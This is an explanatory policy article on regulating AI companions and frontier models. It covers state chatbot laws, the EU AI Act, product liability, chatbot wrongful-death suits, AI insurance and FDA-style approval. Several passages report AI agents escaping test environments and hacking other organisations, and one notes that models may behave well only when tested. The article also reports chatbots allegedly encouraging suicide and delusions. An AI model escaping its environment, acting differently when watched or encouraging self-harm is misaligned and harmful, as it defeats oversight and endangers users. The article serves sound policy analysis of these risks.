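New York's first AI companion law took effect in November 2025. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI, detect suicidal messages and refer people to crisis services. Those that don't comply risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a similar law, SB 243, in October 2025. It also requires companies to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a chatbot (Fortune, 2025).

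By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve required disclosure and a crisis protocol. Only Oregon's law required companies to base part of the protocol on clinical best practice. Hawaii's came closest, requiring evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Varma doubts that California's law, SB 243, will work. Reminding users that the bot isn't human may do little if it seems to care about them, and a company's crisis protocol may be poor. Companies might also avoid finding out how old their users are, since the law's special duties applied only to users they knew were minors.

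In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, saying it would effectively ban minors from using the technology, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. In September 2026 he signed a compromise, SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide. They are one of several families that have brought wrongful-death suits.

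Most of Adam's Law takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must assess a new companion chatbot's risks to children before releasing it, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, children are limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, and notifications and long-term memory are off. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the bot from expressing romantic interest, flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. Independent audits begin by 2029, though companies with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

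If a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, California's new chatbot law lets the company either notify a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a stricter rule, that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law also removes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, apparently from January 2027, six months before most of the replacement duties take effect.

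New York went further in October 2026 with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. These include claims to be human, flattery, sexually explicit material and personal opinions. The law applies to nearly any generative AI that holds a conversation, with exceptions for tools such as customer service bots that can't talk about anything else.

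One item on New York's list could backfire. It bars chatbots from using information about a minor's mental health that they learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This should stop a chatbot from exploiting what a child has confided, but it could also stop it from considering that the child mentioned suicide the night before. California's law avoids this problem because its limits on memory don't cover information needed to keep the child safe.

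### Two federal agencies

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from user engagement. The agency used a power that lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The order may be more useful for public health than another disclosure rule, because the companies hold most of the data on who uses these products and for how long.

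The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. In November 2025 its advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI for mental health, including a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression. The FDA had not then authorised any generative AI device for mental health. Its approval process matters only for companies that want to make medical claims, and most don't. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes "Psychologist", a chatbot character that claims expertise in empathy and answers anxious messages with reassurance. A company can offer a character like this as entertainment, even if its users treat it as a therapist. Adam's Law addresses part of this problem by requiring reasonable measures to stop companions from trying to diagnose or treat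 children, unless the FDA regulates the companion as a medical device.

### What the companies say

OpenAI mostly argues for access. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, writes that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. This is a good argument against banning teenagers from general chatbots but a weak defence of AI companions, and the same teenager can use ChatGPT both to do homework and to confide in. O'Leary also defends ChatGPT's memory because it helps the chatbot recognise worrying patterns over time, which is a fair objection to New York's twelve-hour rule.

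Privacy is a harder problem, because a company has to check everyone's age to know which users are children. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, from the Business Council, New York's main business lobby, objected that an earlier version of the bill would make adults hand over sensitive data to use ordinary features. The final law requires companies to delete the data after the check and to offer at least one method that preserves anonymity or doesn't need government identification. California lets companies skip age checks if they give every user the children's protections, though few adults would want a chatbot that stops after two hours.

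The Business Council also complained that a tutoring bot could break the law by telling a student "I think you did a great job on that answer." The legislature dropped some provisions the council disliked, including a right for individuals to sue and a ban on words like "I" and "me," but kept the ban on personal opinions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, instead recommends transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that complicates compliance without protecting children.

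Companies have also tried to shape the laws they say they support. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed an earlier California bill before the company worked with one of the bill's sponsors, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, on a ballot measure (KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). Shortly before SB 1119 passed, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, although Gizmodo reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had any part in that. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Such exemptions matter because, if Rose's paradox holds for chatbots, a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users could do more total harm than a much riskier companion app with a few million.

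Courts have not settled the companies' free speech argument. Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, argued in a wrongful-death case that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots tell users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. If higher courts decide that it is, New York's ban on opinions and flattery will probably be harder to defend than California's risk assessments and audits.

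## Product safety and product liability law

California will require risk assessments for companion chatbots. European toymakers have long had a similar duty to analyse a toy's hazards before selling it. That duty comes from product safety law, which sets conditions a product must meet before it goes on sale. Product liability law applies later and makes the manufacturer pay when a defective product hurts someone. The European Union has extended both to AI. The United States has no federal safety law for frontier models, so Americans harmed by a chatbot mostly depend on liability law.

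### How a toy gets its CE mark

European legislators once tried to write technical details into the law, and agreeing on a single directive could take ten years. Since 1985 they have mostly written "essential requirements" in general terms and left the details to private standards bodies. For example, the law requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to choke on. The toy standard EN 71 provides a test for this, in which no part may fit entirely inside a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide that represents a small child's throat.

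A toymaker doesn't have to follow the standard. But if the European Commission has listed it as "harmonised", authorities presume that a toy which meets the standard also meets the law, and the maker can assess the toy's conformity itself. A maker that departs from the standard has to submit a sample to an outside laboratory, known as a notified body. Either way, the maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the letters CE on the toy.

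The CE mark on a toy is the manufacturer's own statement that the toy meets the law, though shoppers may take it for a government seal of approval. Government inspectors, known as market surveillance authorities, mostly get involved once the toy is on sale. They can test it and order the maker to withdraw it from sale or, if the danger is serious, to recall toys already sold.

Outside audits don't guarantee that a product is safe either. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited its quality system. The auditors looked at paperwork and announced their visits in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

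The EU's AI Act copies this system for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider will need a declaration of conformity and a CE mark, and under *Article 83* authorities will be able to take a system off the market for missing paperwork alone if the provider doesn't supply it. None of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards.

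### The duties of frontier developers

The toy procedure suits frontier models badly because a general-purpose model has no particular use to test it for. The AI Act therefore has a separate chapter for such models, and its strictest duties depend on "systemic risk". *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the law, defines this as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health", safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, as when a flaw in one model affects every app built on it.

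Public health comes first in that list, and the definition sets no minimum number of victims. American state bills on frontier AI instead define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The European definition covers far more of what worries doctors, including mass manipulation. It is also much easier to argue about, since people can count deaths but may never agree on whether a model has significantly harmed society as a whole.

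The Commission can skip some of this argument when a developer crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the model is then presumed dangerous and the developer has to rebut that presumption. A harmonised standard works in roughly the opposite way, since a toymaker who meets it gets a presumption that the toy is safe.

The Act requires the provider of such a model to test it, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as examples of systemic risks.

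The provider never needs the Commission's permission to release the model. It has to notify the Commission that the model exists, do the required work and keep evidence of it. No harmonised standard exists yet, so most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice instead. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". The company itself makes that determination. The Act doesn't require third-party evaluation, as CSIS points out, but the code commits signatories to bring in outside evaluators in many cases.

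This is much closer to a toymaker checking its own toys than to a drug company waiting for a licence. But a toymaker can use a 32-millimetre cylinder to test for choking hazards. Nobody has built an equivalent test for loss of control, so two honest companies could examine the same model under the same code and reach opposite conclusions.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the preferred first step. If these fail, the AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, require safety measures, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require measures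 against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, before fining a company the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its side. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

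For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion, which might not deter it from a release that would earn $2 billion. A year's exclusion from the European market would probably cost it far more, so the power to restrict a model seems the more serious threat. But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can get around a restriction by saying it has shut down the offending model and is now using a different one.

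The AI Office began by formally requesting information about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient.

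On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Soares writes that it had earlier admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another escape, in May. The duty to report already applied then, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

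### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't cover what happened. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts OpenAI's breach outside the reporting rules, even though it may be the most consequential AI security incident so far.

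The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this reading some support because it requires providers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development, wording that would be nearly pointless if the duties began only at release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company can reply that Article 55 doesn't yet apply to an unreleased model.

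One could reconcile the two by holding that the duties also cover the development of any model the company eventually releases. But then whether the law covered an escape in July would depend on whether the company chose to release the model in October, and a company could avoid the rules by never releasing its most dangerous model.

The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial that someone sets up outside the laboratory to gather data. Nobody set up the break-ins at live companies, so the exception does not appear to cover them. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act needs an update to cover models that escape.

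The Act counts a system as in service once its provider supplies it for the provider's "own use in the Union", and Pistillo argues that this can include internal deployment, where the company's own staff use the system. Article 2(6) separately exempts only systems developed and used solely for scientific research. On this reading, a model that the legal department also uses to draft contracts would fall within the Act. But Pistillo thinks the Act probably doesn't cover tests that take place before anyone at the company starts using the model.

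Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, attributes this problem to the Act's origin as product legislation. Product law can safely ignore what happens before a toy is sold, because a toy in a warehouse can't hurt anyone, but an AI model can harm people outside the company while it is still on its developer's servers. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the companies have a strong textual argument that the Act doesn't cover models they never release. The Court of Justice may well have to settle the matter.

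### Strict liability and the new European directive

Most rich countries have replaced negligence with strict liability for defective products, so an injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a new kettle explodes and burns someone, the manufacturer can be liable however careful it was.

The simplest defect is one that makes a single unit differ from the rest, like a crack in a bottle. A design defect affects every unit, and American courts often judge a design by asking whether the maker could have used a safer one at reasonable cost. That test revives much of the argument about whether the maker was careful. A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning.

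The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server, but exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale from updates it controls.

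The most important changes for AI concern proof, and they would help claimants who cannot examine a large model themselves. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act might help an injured person win. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can shift the burden of proof to the company by showing that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm.

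The law still has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. A company hacked by an AI agent would have to claim under another law, as would a person whose only loss is financial. In most cases the maker can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence is awkward for AI, because developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model can do. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can also argue that a product left its control against its will, and wondered whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it didn't want its model to escape.

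### The chatbot death suits

American courts have usually refused to treat ideas and information as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. It held that the publisher was not liable because the fault was in the book's content. A chatbot's replies are also words, so families suing over a death have mostly challenged the app's design.

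The first major ruling came in the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google. In May 2025, in the same decision that left the free speech question open, the judge allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. She also allowed claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. One trial judge had therefore accepted, at an early stage, that a chatbot app can be a product, but no jury decided whether this app was defective or caused Setzer's death.

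The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named its law, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversation. As an example of a safer design, they pointed to ChatGPT's existing refusal of requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI replied that November that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years earlier, and that he had broken its terms of use. Most of these factual claims could be true together, and a jury would still have to decide what caused his death.

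Statistics may not help the families much. American civil courts generally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a chatbot raised its users' risk of suicide by 20%. Of every 120 suicides among them, 100 would have happened anyway, so the chatbot would have caused one in six. No family could win on that figure alone, because in any given case the chatbot probably wasn't the cause. The risk would have to more than double before statistics alone could meet the standard of proof. Chat logs can provide the missing evidence by showing what the chatbot said in a particular case, which is one reason these suits are stronger than many pollution claims.

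Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the paranoid delusions of the son who killed her. Of these victims, she most resembles the pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, because the danger came from someone else's use of the product.

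### Liability instead of licensing

In September 2026 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, told developers who wanted to slow down to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes the remark and, though unsympathetic to Sacks, agrees that liability is a key issue, because technology companies have spent a quarter of a century leaving other people to bear the costs of their products.

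There is a good case for using liability rather than licensing to deal with ordinary harms. A licensing agency has to decide in advance which precautions are worthwhile, and it may know less about the model than the people who built it. Under liability, the developer makes that decision and must pay damages if it decides badly. Liability doesn't delay useful products, and it gives large companies less chance to shape an approval process that keeps small rivals out. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents that they wouldn't otherwise publish.

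*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out when liability works better than regulation. Liability works well when firms know more about the risks than regulators do, and it costs little to administer because courts act only after an accident. It works badly when firms can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit. All of these conditions apply to AI, so people can use the same theory to argue for either liability or regulation. Courts can mostly deal with a biased hiring tool or a defamatory chatbot, but not with an engineered epidemic, because the developer could not pay for the harm and investigators might never find out which model the culprit had used.

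Sacks's argument also assumes that legislators will leave liability law unchanged. American product liability is mostly state law, and the Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, so a broadly worded statute could weaken the remedy Sacks recommends. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would strengthen that remedy by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

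When a firm causes more harm than it can pay for, its victims can go largely uncompensated, as many asbestos victims did. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and by the time thousands of workers could prove what had made them ill, the manufacturer Johns-Manville could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust that took over its debts has paid many claimants between 5% and 10% of what their claims were worth.

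AI products change faster than asbestos products did, so delays in proving harm are more of a problem. Garcia's case settled without a trial almost two years after the death, and by then developers had replaced their models several times. After a catastrophe, there might be no working court and no solvent company to sue. The threat of damages can still deter people beforehand, but only if they expect to survive and have enough money left to pay.

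The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk. If one in every 10,000 such accidents would turn into a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $1 billion per accident. A developer whose model did $10 million of damage would therefore pay that plus $1 billion, which a large company could afford. This is an ingenious answer to the judgment-proof problem. But the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be a hundred times as large. The court would also need to know how likely such an accident was to become a catastrophe.

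### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers might supply such figures. Weil has argued that liability insurance should be compulsory because an insurer risks its own capital when it judges a developer to be safe. A more dangerous developer would pay a higher premium, well before any trial.

Insurers have so far been reluctant to cover AI risks. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as its potential lawsuits might require, and notes that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* compares AI insurance with cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature. Cyber insurers learned to price the risk but did little to reduce it, and even then they never developed the means to check whether customers were secure.

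Catastrophe bonds could add money from outside the insurance industry. Investors buy a bond that pays a high yield, and they lose their money if a disaster defined in the contract occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes them as a backstop for extreme AI risk. Since investors normally pay in at the start, victims would not have to rely on the developer's solvency. Investors would still want to know how likely they were to lose their money, and insurers usually estimate that from past losses.

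Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argue in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government already has a way to estimate losses without data on past ones, which it uses for terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a programme under which insurers must offer terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run an annual "data call", in which it writes a detailed scenario and insurers estimate what the event would cost them and the government. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers.

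In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and has insurers assume that cloud service returns within a week. The insurers then estimate property damage, business losses and disability claims. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

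Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI, with scenarios such as a financial meltdown or the collapse of infrastructure. They think the scenarios would be useful even without the numbers, because writing one forces people to consider what might have prevented the disaster. They concede that an AI disaster could be global and set off others, so the exercise might have to grow until it hardly resembled the original. They reply that many of the consequences would be familiar. A power cut does the same damage whether a terrorist or an AI agent causes it, and insurers already know how to estimate that damage. They add that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001.

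That comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because the terrorism insurance market recovered with a government backstop. The backstop also applies only to the first $100 billion of insured losses a year, or 1% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. But the data call doesn't depend on the backstop, and at that price it seems well worth trying for AI.

Its main weakness is that it measures how large a disaster would be but not how likely it is. The government picks the scenario, and insurers estimate the losses as if it had already happened. A thousand insurers could agree that an AI-assisted epidemic would cost $10 trillion without estimating whether to expect one every fifty years or every million years, and an insurer can't set a premium without that estimate. It is therefore hard to see how underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by playing down the least plausible catastrophes, as Carpenter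 and colleagues expect.

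## Medicines approval as a model for AI

Insurers can't price an AI catastrophe because nobody knows how likely one is. Medicines regulators face a milder form of this problem with every new drug. They make the manufacturer run experiments, and they keep the drug off the market until the results satisfy them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this. At a Senate hearing in 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an agency that would license the most capable models.

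### How the FDA got its veto

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

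In 1937 it was legal for the Massengill company to sell Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine, without testing its safety. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the company's only offence was the name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't, so the FDA could seize it for misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. With help from local officials, they recovered all of the 240 gallons except the roughly six that had caused all the deaths.

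A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. It passed the following June and required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA's veto was still weak, because a company could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within 60 days.

In 1960 a new medical officer at the agency, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. She thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate and kept refusing to approve it despite constant pressure from the company. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which turned out to affect thousands of babies.

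Kelsey was right about the evidence, but she could also wait for reports of harm from countries that had allowed thalidomide earlier. A regulator couldn't count on this with an AI model whose first disaster might affect every country at once. Her veto also left a gap, because the law controlled sales much more tightly than experiments. The company had already given thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) counts 17 births of deformed infants tied to the drug in the United States. The EU's AI Act may have a similar gap for models that escape during testing.

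Congress responded with the 1962 amendments, named after Senator Estes Kefauver and Representative Oren Harris. After that, a company needed the FDA's explicit approval for a drug and could no longer treat the agency's silence as approval. It also had to prove that the drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies on people who had consented to take part.

Requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kefauver's hearings had begun with drug prices and misleading advertising, and the bill had stalled until thalidomide gave it a chance to pass. A 2024 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who thought that even the 1962 rules wouldn't have kept the drug out, because animal tests would have revealed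 the danger only in the right strain of rodent. This is a fair objection to the popular version of the story, and it applies to AI as well, since a test finds only the harms it is able to detect. But there is still good reason to require proof of benefit, because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what the patient gains.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study, estimates that a typical drug goes through three to six years of laboratory and animal work, six or seven years of human trials, and six to 12 months of review.

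The FDA's first chance to block a drug comes before any human takes it. The company must submit its animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for the trials, and the agency has 30 days to look for unreasonable risks. It can stop the trials with a "clinical hold", though it rarely does.

The trials then run in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what dose the body tolerates. In Phase 2, they test it on up to several hundred patients over as long as two years. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It is the first phase large enough to show whether the drug helps, and it provides most of the safety data. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass Phase 3. This means that six or seven of every hundred drugs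 that enter human trials pass all three phases.

For decades the FDA generally wanted two successful Phase 3 trials. If a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial, it has a one in 1,600 chance of looking effective in two. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one trial would normally be enough, because biological evidence and better statistics now provide other reasons for confidence. BioPharma Dive noted that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had already relied on a single pivotal trial.

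A company that thinks it has enough evidence sends the FDA everything it has, including reports on all its studies. The agency takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete, and then has 6 to 10 months to review it. Doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists each review their own part. Inspectors visit the trial sites to look for invented or missing data, and others check the factory. If the reviewers are unsure, they can ask a committee of outside experts. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use and works out with the company what doctors will read on the label about doses and side effects.

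Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including even one case. The FDA's *Step 5* acknowledges that it is impossible to have complete safety information when a drug is approved. The agency therefore collects reports of side effects from companies, doctors and patients after approval, and it has built a system to search insurance claims and health records for patterns. Companies generally need its permission to change an approved drug's formulation, strength or label.

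The FDA can also take a drug off the market, but it usually adds a warning instead. A study summarised by the Alliance for Patient Access, an advocacy group, covered safety problems found after approval. The FDA withdrew 3 drugs, put its most serious warning on 61 and issued safety notices about 59.

### What approval takes for granted

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) gives the most careful account of whether medicines-style approval would work for frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before taking some further step, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. The regulator needs both the tests and the power to refuse. President Biden's 2023 executive order made some AI developers report test results to the government, but they could release their models whatever the results were. A regulator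 that issues licences without requiring tests learns very little.

Drug companies that need a regulator's approval test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to convince than their own managers. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since their newest drugs earn the most and they will need approval for future ones.

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make this possible for medicines:

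- The regulator can identify the product, which is a molecule.
- It knows which firms develop new drugs, partly because they apply for patents.
- It knows roughly what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it does.
- It can see that trials are happening, because companies register them and hospitals help to run them.
- Firms can't easily develop and sell a new drug in secret, since insurers wouldn't pay for it.
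- The industry is small enough to watch, and doctors police how patients use its products.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions but falls far short of others. The leading developers are well known, and training a frontier model takes so many chips that a data centre's owner would probably notice.

One difficulty is defining the product. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model on a little extra data, and a customer can connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change can make the model more dangerous. If each modified version counts as a new product, the regulator will always have more versions to review, and if none does, its approval will soon cover models it has never examined. Patients who all take the same pill provide data that can be usefully combined, but customers who each modify a model differently may not. Many companies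 that build products on a model also lack the information they would need to test it properly.

Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle. They draw on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. The uncertainty about AI may be worse, because no one has thought of some of the possible events. Frontier models are usually tested by adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which Carpenter and Ezell compare to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests never included a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well because it is being tested, a problem toxicologists don't face when they test a drug's effects on the liver.

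They also warn against the opposite mistake of adopting the strictest possible rule just because we can imagine the end of the world. A sensible exercise would also consider how people would respond to the danger.

The risks from AI can also spread across borders, as most drug risks don't. The United States could protect its own babies from thalidomide whatever Germany did, but it can't so easily protect itself from a model that a foreign company releases without review or that thieves copy from a developer's servers. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that countries would need to coordinate their rules much more closely for AI than for medicines.

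An AI model can be stolen and cause harm even if its developer never releases it, whereas a drug that fails its trials hurts nobody once it is shelved. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or for running the data centres where they train and store their models. The question seems more urgent now that models have broken out of test environments. Drug law provides for a 30-day review before human trials, and an AI regulator could similarly review a developer's plans before a model gets internet access during testing.

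An approval system for AI would need staff to enforce it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI. The FDA itself is short of staff, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that it still hasn't recovered from mass departures in 2025.

### What could still be tried

Carpenter and Ezell don't consider any of these obstacles permanent. The FDA's powers took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government inspect and remove drugs only after they were on sale, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962. In between, pharmacologists and statisticians worked out how to run a good trial.

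They suggest that AI regulation could develop in a similar way. Governments could start with lighter rules, such as registering models and reporting incidents, and use what they learn to decide which models to cover and what to measure. Countries could also try different rules and copy the ones that work. European drug regulators started out more lenient than the FDA and moved toward its standards, so such experiments need not lead countries to adopt the weakest rules.

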